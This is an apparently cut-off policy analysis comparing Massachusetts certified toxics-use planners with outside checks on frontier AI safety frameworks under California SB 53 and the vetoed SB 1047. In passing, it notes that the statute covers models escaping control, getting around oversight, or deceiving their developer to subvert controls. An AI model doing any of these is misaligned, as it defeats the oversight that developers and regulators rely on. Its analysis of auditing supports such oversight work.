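# Certified planners and third-party plan review as models for checking frontier AI safety frameworks

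## What frontier AI safety laws ask for and what an outside check adds

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that develops the most capable AI models describes how it identifies, assesses and reduces the risk that those models will contribute to a catastrophe. Companies began writing them voluntarily. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a preparedness framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025.

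California then made the document compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Its effective date was January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted laws for developers of the same size. All of these laws require the developer to write and follow its own plan, and most do not specify who outside the company checks the plan or the company's conduct.

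### Regulation through the firm's own plan

Scholars of regulation call this design management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a regulator can step in: when a firm plans, when it acts, and when the results reach the public. A regulator can require a technology at the acting stage, such as a particular kind of chimney filter, or it can limit the results, such as the quantity of pollutant, and let the firm choose how to meet the limit. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and, under many such laws, follow those procedures.

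US food safety rules illustrate this pattern. A meat processor must chart its production line, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor those limits, and decide in advance what to do if a reading exceeds the limit. The government inspects the plan and records but does not choose the limits.

Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when two conditions are both met. The first is that firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technical rule suits them all. The second is that the regulator cannot easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. Chemical accidents meet the second condition because they are rare, and a plant that had no explosion last year may still be badly run. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends the argument to AI, because models change quickly and differ in design, training data and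 use, and a fixed rule would require a regulator to know in advance which precautions are right. Catastrophic risk from AI also seems to meet the second condition, for the same reason as chemical accidents.

A legislature that chooses this approach must still decide whether to require the plan, the carrying out of the plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice with a few quantities. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net private gain from carrying out the plan, which the firm learns only once it has done the planning. Left alone, a firm plans only if the gain it expects, E(*M*), is greater than *C*, and it carries out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. Three cases need a law:

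- If E(*M*) is below *C* but *M* would turn out positive, a duty to plan is enough. The firm would not have looked for improvements on its own, but once it has found them it will adopt them out of self-interest. The Massachusetts toxics law rests on this theory.
- If the firm would plan anyway but *M* turns out negative, the law has to compel the carrying out, with an expected penalty larger than the firm's loss.
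- If the firm would neither plan nor carry out the plan, the law needs both duties. Coglianese and Lazer consider this probably the most common case.

A firm with a duty to carry out whatever plan it writes has a reason to write the cheapest plan it can defend, and to not mention costlier measures that would protect the public better. A regulator that checks only whether the firm carries out its plan would miss this, so it also needs some way to judge the planning.

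### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a developer of such models whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

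The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

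The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
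5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that these processes happen;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

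The act requires a developer to "describe" its approach, but lets the developer decide where a capability threshold should lie and which mitigations are good enough.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five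 years.

Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term "critical safety incident" covers theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers one kind of incident before anyone has been harmed, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke that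 behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It remains legally unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

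The act mentions third parties in two places, the fifth subject of the framework and the line in the transparency report about outside evaluators. Both require the developer to describe the use of outsiders but not to hire any, and a developer could apparently report that they played no part. Both clauses also concern the assessment of risks and mitigations, and neither requires an outsider to check whether the company follows its framework. The act doesn't direct any state office to approve frameworks or inspect developers against them either, so evidence of a breach is likely to come from the developer's own publications and reports, or from employees in safety roles, whom the act protects from retaliation if they report a violation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists that provision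 among those missing from its successor. Illinois has since put an audit duty into its own law.

### Three questions a checker can ask

Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and will add filters to any model that scores above a stated threshold. An outsider could check three things. The first is whether the plan is adequate, which depends on whether the threshold is sensible and the test can detect the ability. The second is whether the developer follows the plan by running the test before release and turning on any required filters. The third is whether the plan works, which the outsider could check by trying to get dangerous help from the filtered model. The three checks can give different results, because a company can fully follow a weak plan, and a model can turn out to be harmless even if the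 company ignored its plan.

Plan certification addresses adequacy, in that a qualified person signs a judgment that a plan meets the legal requirements for plans, but it doesn't establish whether the firm acts on the plan. SB 53 requires no such signature, and the nearest AI example is a scoring exercise. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers assessed only documents, and they list as a limitation that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Their criteria also go well beyond California's requirements, and the value of a certificate of adequacy depends on the standard used. Someone who certified a framework against SB 53 would confirm that it covers the ten required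 subjects, and could honestly certify one with lax thresholds.

A compliance audit examines whether a firm follows the law and its own plan. Homewood and colleagues call the voluntary form a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission compliance reviews of their frameworks. A reviewer might turn the framework into a list of controls and check that each one exists, or into a list of processes and grade how mature each one is. For the biological weapons promise, the reviewer would compare the date of the test with the date of release and interview the staff who ran the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly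 because most frameworks are new, little information is public, and no standardized external audit exists.

Model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Model evaluation comes closest to checking whether the precautions work, but it covers only part of that. It does not show how well the company guards the weights, or whether a manager can overrule a bad result. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

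The field has not settled on what "audit" means. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" for a broad exercise that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and also evaluates its systems and practices against outside standards, with access to non-public information. Such an audit could cover all three questions. If a statute requires an "audit" without defining the term, the requirement might refer to any one of them.

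### What a checking system has to settle

Homewood and colleagues break a compliance review into six decisions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer uses, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what outsiders learn, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the review happens. A legal regime also has to deal with money and with reviewers who do the job badly. Whichever question the checker is asking, the design has these parts:

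- The reviewer's credential. Someone has to decide who may do the work and what proves their competence. For AI, the candidates that Homewood and colleagues consider include the Big Four accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and evaluation organizations such as METR.
- The object of review, which may be the text of the plan, the firm's conduct, the model, or some combination of them.
- Selection and payment. Under an auditee-pays model the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, but a public body could take over either role.
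- Access. A reviewer may see only published documents, or may also see internal reports, interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems.
- Timing. Reviews can follow the calendar, or an event such as a new model or a serious incident can trigger them.
- Discipline of the reviewer. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a third-party checker gives the regulator a second party to watch: it must ask whether the firm complied and, if not, whether the checker should have noticed. Someone then needs the power to suspend or remove a checker who should have.
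- The consequence of a bad finding. It might go into a confidential report and change nothing, or it might hold up a release until the developer complies.

Two existing systems offer useful comparisons. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, the state authorizes individual planners to judge and certify plans that firms write for themselves. The law does not require firms to carry out these plans, so the case shows plan certification almost in isolation. In shipping, organizations audit ships and shipping companies for flag states, the countries where ships are registered. These organizations examine whether a company follows its own safety system, and inspectors in foreign ports provide a second check on their work.

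## How the independent audit fell out of California's frontier AI bills

California legislators twice wrote a compulsory independent audit into a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The first bill, SB 1047, required an audit when it reached Governor Newsom in 2024, and he vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, had no audit requirement in early July 2025. Legislators added one in the middle of that month and removed it by September 5, about three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. SB 1047 and the July text of SB 53 called the developer's plan a "safety and security protocol", and the September text called it a "frontier AI framework".

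### SB 1047: from an optional check to an annual duty

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Early versions required developers to audit their own compliance with their protocols and bring in third parties "as appropriate", which left the use of outside auditors largely up to them. A proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, would run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors.

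In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to make the outside audit compulsory. Its bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), contains the proposed text. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, include the auditor's certificate in it. Accreditation would have lasted three years, with extensions possible.

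This design gave the state control of the auditor's credential. The committee recognized that whoever accredited auditors would also have power over how strictly the law applied, so it put the Frontier Model Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the two houses of the Legislature would choose the other two.

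The June text also addressed the problem that a plan can be too vague to audit. It required developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them, and to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

By the time the Legislature passed the bill, the audit had become annual. The late text of *SB 1047* required each developer to retain a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026, two years sooner than the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed, to audit its compliance with the bill's rules for developers. The auditor had to produce a report, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. According to *SB 53* (2025), the committee's July 2025 analysis of the successor bill, the Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards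 under SB 1047. The public and the attorney general would have had access to redacted records, and the attorney general could have asked for the full versions.

An audit of this kind would have covered more than the developer's own promises. SB 1047 required developers to make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. To report that a developer had complied, the auditor would have had to judge which safeguards were reasonable and which risks were not, so what the bill called a compliance audit would have been partly an audit of adequacy.

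### The reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He said it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so. He also said it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading.

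The long extracts that the committee reproduced from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 don't mention audits, so they give no evidence that he vetoed the bill because of its audit duty. His warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" referred to its focus on large models. He accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols, that bad actors should face enforceable consequences, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

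### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, as SB 53's supporters acknowledged, but in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length to justify adding audits.

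The working group argued that disclosure by developers is valuable but insufficient, because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of a technology that is developing this fast. It called outside risk assessment "essential" for filling the gap. At the time, it noted, developers or contractors working for them evaluated the risks of some prominent models. The working group called these first-party and second-party evaluations, and it saw three advantages in going beyond them to third parties:

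- Scale. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any developer employs or hires.
- Diversity. People from other places, institutions and disciplines can notice problems that a developer's own staff overlook.
- Independence. An assessment is more trustworthy if the assessor has no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

The group also expected developers to benefit. A company that could show verified compliance with good practice might reduce its exposure to lawsuits, and companies might compete on safety if verified results were published. The group suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to carry out standardized evaluations.

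These arguments support an audit mandate less directly than the committee implied. The working group was mostly describing a large and varied pool of outsiders who test models for risks. A statutory auditor is usually one firm, hired by the developer to check whether the developer kept to its plan, so the arguments from scale and diversity do not apply. The argument from independence may even count against such an audit, because the working group wanted assessors to have no contractual tie to the developer.

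The report also recorded doubts from people who commented on a draft in March 2025. They described third-party evaluation as an immature field that lacked agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and said that evaluators had trouble getting access to models and systems.

### The audit clause in the July 2025 draft of SB 53

After SB 1047 was vetoed, an audit requirement returned for about seven weeks in SB 53, but the enacted law does not include it. The version of SB 53 dated July 8, 2025, like the enacted law, only required developers to describe any use they made of outside assessors. The committee observed that New York's legislature had just passed a bill with an audit duty, and called that duty "arguably the most significant difference" between the New York bill and SB 53. Wiener agreed to add audits in a package of committee amendments for the July 16 hearing.

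Under the new clause, every large developer had to retain an independent third-party auditor at least once a year from January 1, 2030. The auditor's report had to cover two matters:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, including any instances of substantial noncompliance in the previous year;
- any instances in which the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to determine whether the developer had complied.

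Without the clarity check, a developer could have evaded the compliance audit by writing a protocol too vague for an auditor to find a violation. The check replaced SB 1047's direct requirement to write protocols in checkable terms. A developer could still write a vague protocol, but the auditor would have to point this out every year.

The clause did not direct the auditor to consider whether the protocol was good enough, although in explaining it the committee wrote that California needed auditors who could evaluate whether developers used appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer with a clear but lax protocol could therefore have received a clean report every year. SB 53 contained no rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so its audit was narrower in this respect than the SB 1047 audit.

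The clause required developers to give the auditor everything they produced to comply with the act and any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment. This broad access addressed one of the complaints in the comments to the working group, at least for compliance auditors.

The clause was less detailed about who could do the audit. It created no license or accreditation for auditors. The auditor had to employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The amendments did not define "independent". SB 1047 had assigned the writing of audit standards to its board, but the amendments gave no public body that job.

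The findings would have gone mainly to the state. The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years, and the auditor would have had to send the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit. The amendments exempted these summaries from California's public records law. The attorney general could have shared them with the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but could have published only anonymized and aggregated information, so the public would not have learned which developer had failed its audit. The summaries would still have had some force, because they would have given the attorney general, the only official able to sue, an outside account of the developer's conduct each year.

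#### What the draft did about bad auditors

An auditor could face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation. The clause required the summary to "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome of the audit, and it prohibited the auditor from knowingly including a material misrepresentation, or omitting a material fact, in the summary or the full report. It did not mention negligence or set a standard of care for the audit. An auditor who did shallow work in good faith, missed a serious breach and reported the result accurately would apparently not have committed a violation.

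The auditor's maximum penalty of $10,000 was also low compared with what developers faced. The July amendments graded developers' penalties by knowledge and danger. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, $100,000 in intermediate cases, $1 million for a first knowing violation that did create such a risk, and $10 million for a repeat of that most serious kind. The auditor's maximum stayed the same however much the auditor knew and however dangerous the breach, and an unlicensed auditor could not be punished by the loss of a license. The clause may have been enough to deter a careless omission from the summary, but it seems much less likely to have deterred an auditor who expected years of fees from a grateful client.

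#### The two texts side by side

The audit was one of several outside checks on developers that the bill lost or weakened by September.

| Subject | July 2025 text | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from January 1, 2030 | None |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Whether outsiders could repeat the developer's risk assessments | Developer must describe this in its plan | Not among the required subjects |
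| Outside evaluators in the transparency report | When and how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer set | The extent to which they were involved |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who report violations | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | $10 million | $1 million |

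The row on contractors is especially relevant to auditors. The July text counted contractors who assess catastrophic risk as employees for whistleblower protection. It also prohibited contracts that would stop an outside assessment organization from taking evidence of a violation to the attorney general. The committee pointed out in September that, with contractors removed, the act would not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. An auditor whom a developer voluntarily hires under the enacted law can therefore have less legal protection than the July text would have provided.

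California gave up the yearly check on whether developers followed their own protocols, but it stated their duty to follow them more firmly. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the September text added an explicit duty to comply with it.

### The arguments for and against a mandate

The committee made the fullest argument for the audit. It compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and argued that disclosure means little unless someone verifies it. It also argued against waiting for a disaster to show that audits were needed. It cited the working group's example of energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm from their products, and thought that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. That example supports outside scrutiny of a company's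 risk research better than it supports an audit of whether the company follows its own procedures. Scrutiny of research is also closer to what the working group had in mind.

The main objection was that nobody was ready to do the work. This concern appeared in comments to the working group, and the committee acknowledged that it had also come up over other California bills on AI auditing. One of these, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors by 2029, according to CalMatters. The committee replied that the 2030 start gave the industry a "four-year runway". It also argued that government should help create useful markets that would not grow unaided, and that a legal duty to buy audits would create demand for auditors.

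The lead time is a reasonable way to address a shortage of firms and trained staff, because firms hire and train people when they can foresee paying clients. It does less to address the lack of standards, because more demand would not by itself determine what counts as "substantial" compliance or how much testing an auditor must do before reporting that a developer complied. Two auditors could apply very different tests to the same developer, and the developer could choose which one to hire. The July draft left these standards to be worked out before 2030 but did not specify who would do it.

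Trade groups raised concerns about cost and confidentiality, but these concerns were about the bill as a whole. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the committee in July that the required protocols would divert money and staff to planning for hypothetical harms, especially at startups. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied groups warned of substantial compliance costs and compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online.

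Both letters responded to the July 8 text, which contained no audit clause. The objection to publication applies only weakly to the audit requirement added later, because the developer would have kept the full report and the state would have kept the summary confidential. But giving an outside firm access to sensitive files is a separate risk, which the trade groups would probably have raised. In September they worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain even the confidential risk summaries that developers would send to the Office of Emergency Services.

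The cost argument against the audit had also weakened somewhat by then. The committee's July amendments limited the audit to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, which spared most startups. The September text raised the threshold to $500 million, leaving only companies that could more easily afford an audit, but it also removed the audit requirement.

### What the record shows about the removal

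The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill again on September 11, 2025. Its analysis for that hearing, a second document titled *SB 53* (2025), listed thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower since the committee last voted on it, starting with the omission of the audits. The committee gave one reason for all thirteen changes, "to address opposition concerns". It also noted that the audit provision had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but did not explain why that provision in particular was removed.

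The letters that the committee quoted don't mention audits, but this is weak evidence that opponents did not mind audits. The letters in the July analysis came before the audit clause was added, and those in the September analysis responded to a text that no longer had one. Neither analysis would include an objection to audits made in the weeks between.

It is plausible, though only an inference, that the audit was a concession in a larger bargain. It was dropped along with higher penalties, public reports on internal use and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, all of which would have burdened developers. Newsom's veto the year before had also given Wiener a reason to send him a narrower bill. But the committee did not report that the governor's office asked for the change, and the concessions did not win over every opponent. The California Chamber of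 Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless it was amended further, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the September text and praised its reliance on disclosure over technical mandates, but did not discuss audits in its letter.

The other obvious explanation is the immature audit market, which may have persuaded legislators. But the committee had already considered that objection in July and answered it with the 2030 date. If legislators worried only that auditors would not be ready, they could have moved the date back or told an agency to write standards first. Illinois lawmakers have since chosen an earlier date than California's, with annual independent audits from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

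## Certified planners under the Massachusetts toxics law

Massachusetts adopted its Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) in 1989, when the state was running short of places to dispose of hazardous waste. *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Nash, 2012) describes the act as a compromise among industry leaders, environmental groups and state officials. An early draft would have let the state ban or phase out toxic chemicals, but the final act did not include that power. It required plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they use them, write a plan for using less, and have a state-certified planner sign the plan. Plants don't have to carry out their plans.

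A 1986 congressional study found that most managers did not know how to start reducing waste or how to get beyond the simplest measures. According to Nash, the law's drafters wanted managers to learn where and why their plants used toxic chemicals and to consider alternatives systematically.

### What a plant has to write

The detailed rules are in MassDEP's *310 CMR 50.00*, the regulation that the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection issued under the act. They apply to factories and some other businesses, such as mines and transport firms, that have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and use a listed chemical above a yearly threshold. The usual thresholds are:

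- 25,000 pounds, if the plant manufactures or processes the chemical;
- 10,000 pounds, if the plant uses the chemical in some other way, for example to clean parts;
- 1,000 pounds for any of these uses, if the state has designated the chemical a higher hazard substance.

The list contains about 1,400 chemicals, according to Nash. A board of toxicologists and other experts advises on how hazardous each one is, and a state council decides which to add, remove or treat more strictly, so the plant and its planner don't have to work out whether a chemical is dangerous. About 600 facilities were subject to the act when the state introduced alternatives to the standard plan in 2008, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts*.

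A covered plant reports its chemical use to MassDEP by July 1 each year and pays a fee. In even-numbered years it must also complete or update its plan. Six months before the plan is due, the plant must tell all employees which chemicals and processes the plan will cover and ask them for suggestions.

The plan deals with one production unit at a time, meaning a process or line that makes a particular product. For each unit, the plant must:

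1. draw a process flow diagram that shows where each listed chemical enters the process and where it leaves as product, emissions or byproduct, which is waste before any treatment;
2. calculate how much of the chemical it uses and how much becomes waste, both in total and per unit of product, so that a drop in output does not look like an improvement;
3. explain why it uses the chemical and work out the cost, including less visible costs such as insurance, protective equipment and possible liability;
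4. look for alternatives of six kinds, namely a safer input, a reformulated product, a redesigned process, more modern equipment, better operation and maintenance, and recycling within the process;
5. assess whether each alternative is technically and economically feasible;
6. give a reason for rejecting an alternative, or give the costs, savings, expected reductions and schedule for one that it adopts.

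The plant judges economic feasibility by its own investment criteria. It states the discount rate or payback period it used, which must be consistent with how it normally budgets for capital spending. The regulation does not set a target for how much an individual plant should reduce its chemical use.

The full plan stays at the plant, which must keep it and its supporting documents for at least five years. MassDEP can ask for the plan, and its inspectors can enter the plant without a warrant to examine records. MassDEP automatically receives only a summary, with a copy of the planner's certification, the expected change in pounds for each chemical, and the techniques that the plant considered and selected. A plant may abandon a measure it selected, but when it updates its plan two years later, it must explain why it did not carry out any selected measure or fell behind schedule. California's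 SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

### How a person becomes a planner

*Section 12* of the act creates two routes to certification as a planner. An applicant can take a course and pass a state examination, or can show at least two years' work experience in toxics use reduction. Someone who qualifies by experience alone may certify plans only for their own employer's facilities.

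Both routes also require seven years of full-time work in a relevant field. MassDEP defines the fields broadly and includes accounting, marketing and law as well as engineering, manufacturing and environmental compliance. Education can replace up to five of the seven years. Applicants must be able to judge whether a flow diagram matches a plant's operations, whether a proposed change is feasible, and how it would affect costs, workers' health and compliance with other laws.

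The current terms appear in two MassDEP documents, *Instructions for Certification and Recertification General Practice Toxics Use Reduction Planner* (2025) and *Instructions for Certification and Recertification Limited Practice Toxics Use Reduction Planner*.

| | General practice | Limited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whose plans the planner may certify | Any client's | Those of his or her own employer |
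| Course and examination | Required | Optional for applicants with two years' experience in toxics use reduction |
| Application fee | $500 | $100 |
| Renewal | Every two years, for $250 | Every two years, for $75 |
| Continuing education | 30 credits before the first renewal, then 24 each time | 24 credits before the first renewal, then 20 each time |

One credit usually equals an hour of training. A limited practice planner who has passed the examination can move to general practice by paying another $400. A consultant needs the general practice certificate because the regulation does not count a consultant's client as an employer.

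The Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which the act created at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, teaches the course. It takes 48 hours, according to TURI's *Benefits of Planning for TUR*, and more than 1,000 people have trained and become certified. The state had to create this profession quickly because the act gave the department until January 1991 to issue rules on planners and until January 1992 to prepare the examination.

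This is some evidence against the objection that a state can't require outside review until a profession exists to do it. But Massachusetts could recruit planners from established occupations, and they work from a fixed list of chemicals and a prescribed method of analysis. Someone certifying that a frontier AI framework is adequate would have to judge how dangerous a capability is and whether a test can detect it. Experts still disagree about these questions, so a 48-hour course could not teach people how to answer them.

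### What the signature certifies

The planner signs a statement "under penalty of law", based on his or her "independent professional judgment". It certifies that:

- the planner has examined the plan and is familiar with it;
- the plan satisfies the regulation's requirements for plans;
- the plan demonstrates "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of reducing toxics use.

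A senior manager signs a separate statement that the supporting documents exist and that, after asking the people who developed the plan, he or she believes the information is true, accurate and complete. The manager is thus responsible for the facts, and the planner for the quality of the analysis. But Section 50.56 of the regulation requires planners to make their own good faith and reasonable effort to obtain the data they need for the judgment, so they can't simply accept the plant's facts. They must also keep records for five years of how they reviewed the plan.

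Under this standard, the planner judges the effort that went into the plan, not whether the plant will be safe enough. A plan that identifies no worthwhile changes can pass if the plant searched properly, but any plan should fail if the plant ignored obvious alternatives, even if it promises large reductions.

Planners must disclose to their client or employer any financial interest in a technique or equipment evaluated in the plan, and any business relationship with a direct competitor of that client or employer. The rule does not require them to tell MassDEP or the public. Disclosure helps a plant notice that its planner is trying to sell it equipment or has ties to a rival, but it does not address the public's main worry, which is that a planner may go easy on a plant that provides his or her income. The planner rules also don't require a planner who refuses to sign a plan to inform MassDEP,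 and they don't prevent the plant from taking the same plan to another planner.

### A worked example

A fictional plant with 40 employees makes two million metal fittings a year and cleans oil from them in a tank of heated solvent. The solvent is on the state's list, but the state has not designated it a higher hazard substance. The plant uses 24,000 pounds a year, above the 10,000-pound threshold, so it must write a plan.

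The flow diagram shows 24,000 pounds of solvent entering the tank. Of this, 15,000 pounds evaporate, and a contractor takes away the other 9,000 pounds as dirty liquid. The plant chooses 1,000 fittings as its unit of product and uses 12 pounds of solvent per unit. In the first draft, solvent costs $48,000 a year, disposal $9,000 and labor $23,000, for a total of $80,000, or $40 per 1,000 fittings.

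The staff consider all six kinds of technique and identify three options:

| Option | Expected reduction in solvent | Cost | Yearly saving | Payback | Draft decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid and cooling coils for the tank | 6,000 pounds | $20,000 | $12,000 | 1.7 years | Adopt |
| Washing line that uses a water-based cleaner | 24,000 pounds | $180,000 | $30,000 | 6 years | Reject as uneconomic |
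| Machining oil that does not need cleaning off | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Run a trial next spring |

An employee also suggests sending the dirty solvent to an outside recycler, but the act doesn't count off-site recycling as toxics use reduction. The plant normally accepts investments that pay for themselves within three years, so the draft adopts the lid and rejects the washing line.

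The planner now reviews the draft by walking through the plant with the diagram, checking the 24,000 pounds against purchase records, and asking how the staff calculated the cost of using solvent. She finds that they omitted $35,000 a year for ventilation, protective equipment and insurance, which the regulation requires them to consider if relevant. The washing line would eliminate these costs, so the true saving is $65,000 a year and the payback period is about 2.8 years. Under its own rule, the plant can no longer call the washing line uneconomic. The planner refuses to sign until the staff correct the analysis.

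The plant still doesn't have to buy the line. Suppose its largest customer hasn't approved parts cleaned with water, and the managers decide to wait. They record this reason in the plan, and the planner can sign if she thinks they made a reasonable effort to evaluate the option. She can't refuse just because she thinks a three-year payback rule is too strict, since the regulation lets plants use their normal criteria.

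The summary for MassDEP would show a planned reduction of 6,000 pounds, to 18,000 pounds a year, or 9 pounds per 1,000 fittings at the same output. It would list the lid as selected and the washing line as considered. It would not have to include the $180,000 cost, the payback calculation or the reason for waiting. An official could see that the plant had turned down water-based cleaning, but would have to request the plan to judge whether the decision was sensible.

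Acushnet, a Massachusetts company, had spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic degreasing solvent, before replacing it with a cheaper water-based cleaner that worked just as well, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction*. Acushnet's director of environmental affairs credited the act with pushing the company further, although the company had already committed to environmentally conscious planning. The act's approach works best in cases like this, where the change is also good for the company.

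### Planners who work for the plant or wrote the plan

TUR planners are a poor match for the independent auditors in California's abandoned proposals, partly because a limited practice planner works for the company whose plan he or she certifies. The act provided for this directly as a normal arrangement, and TURI reports that companies increasingly send their own staff to its course.

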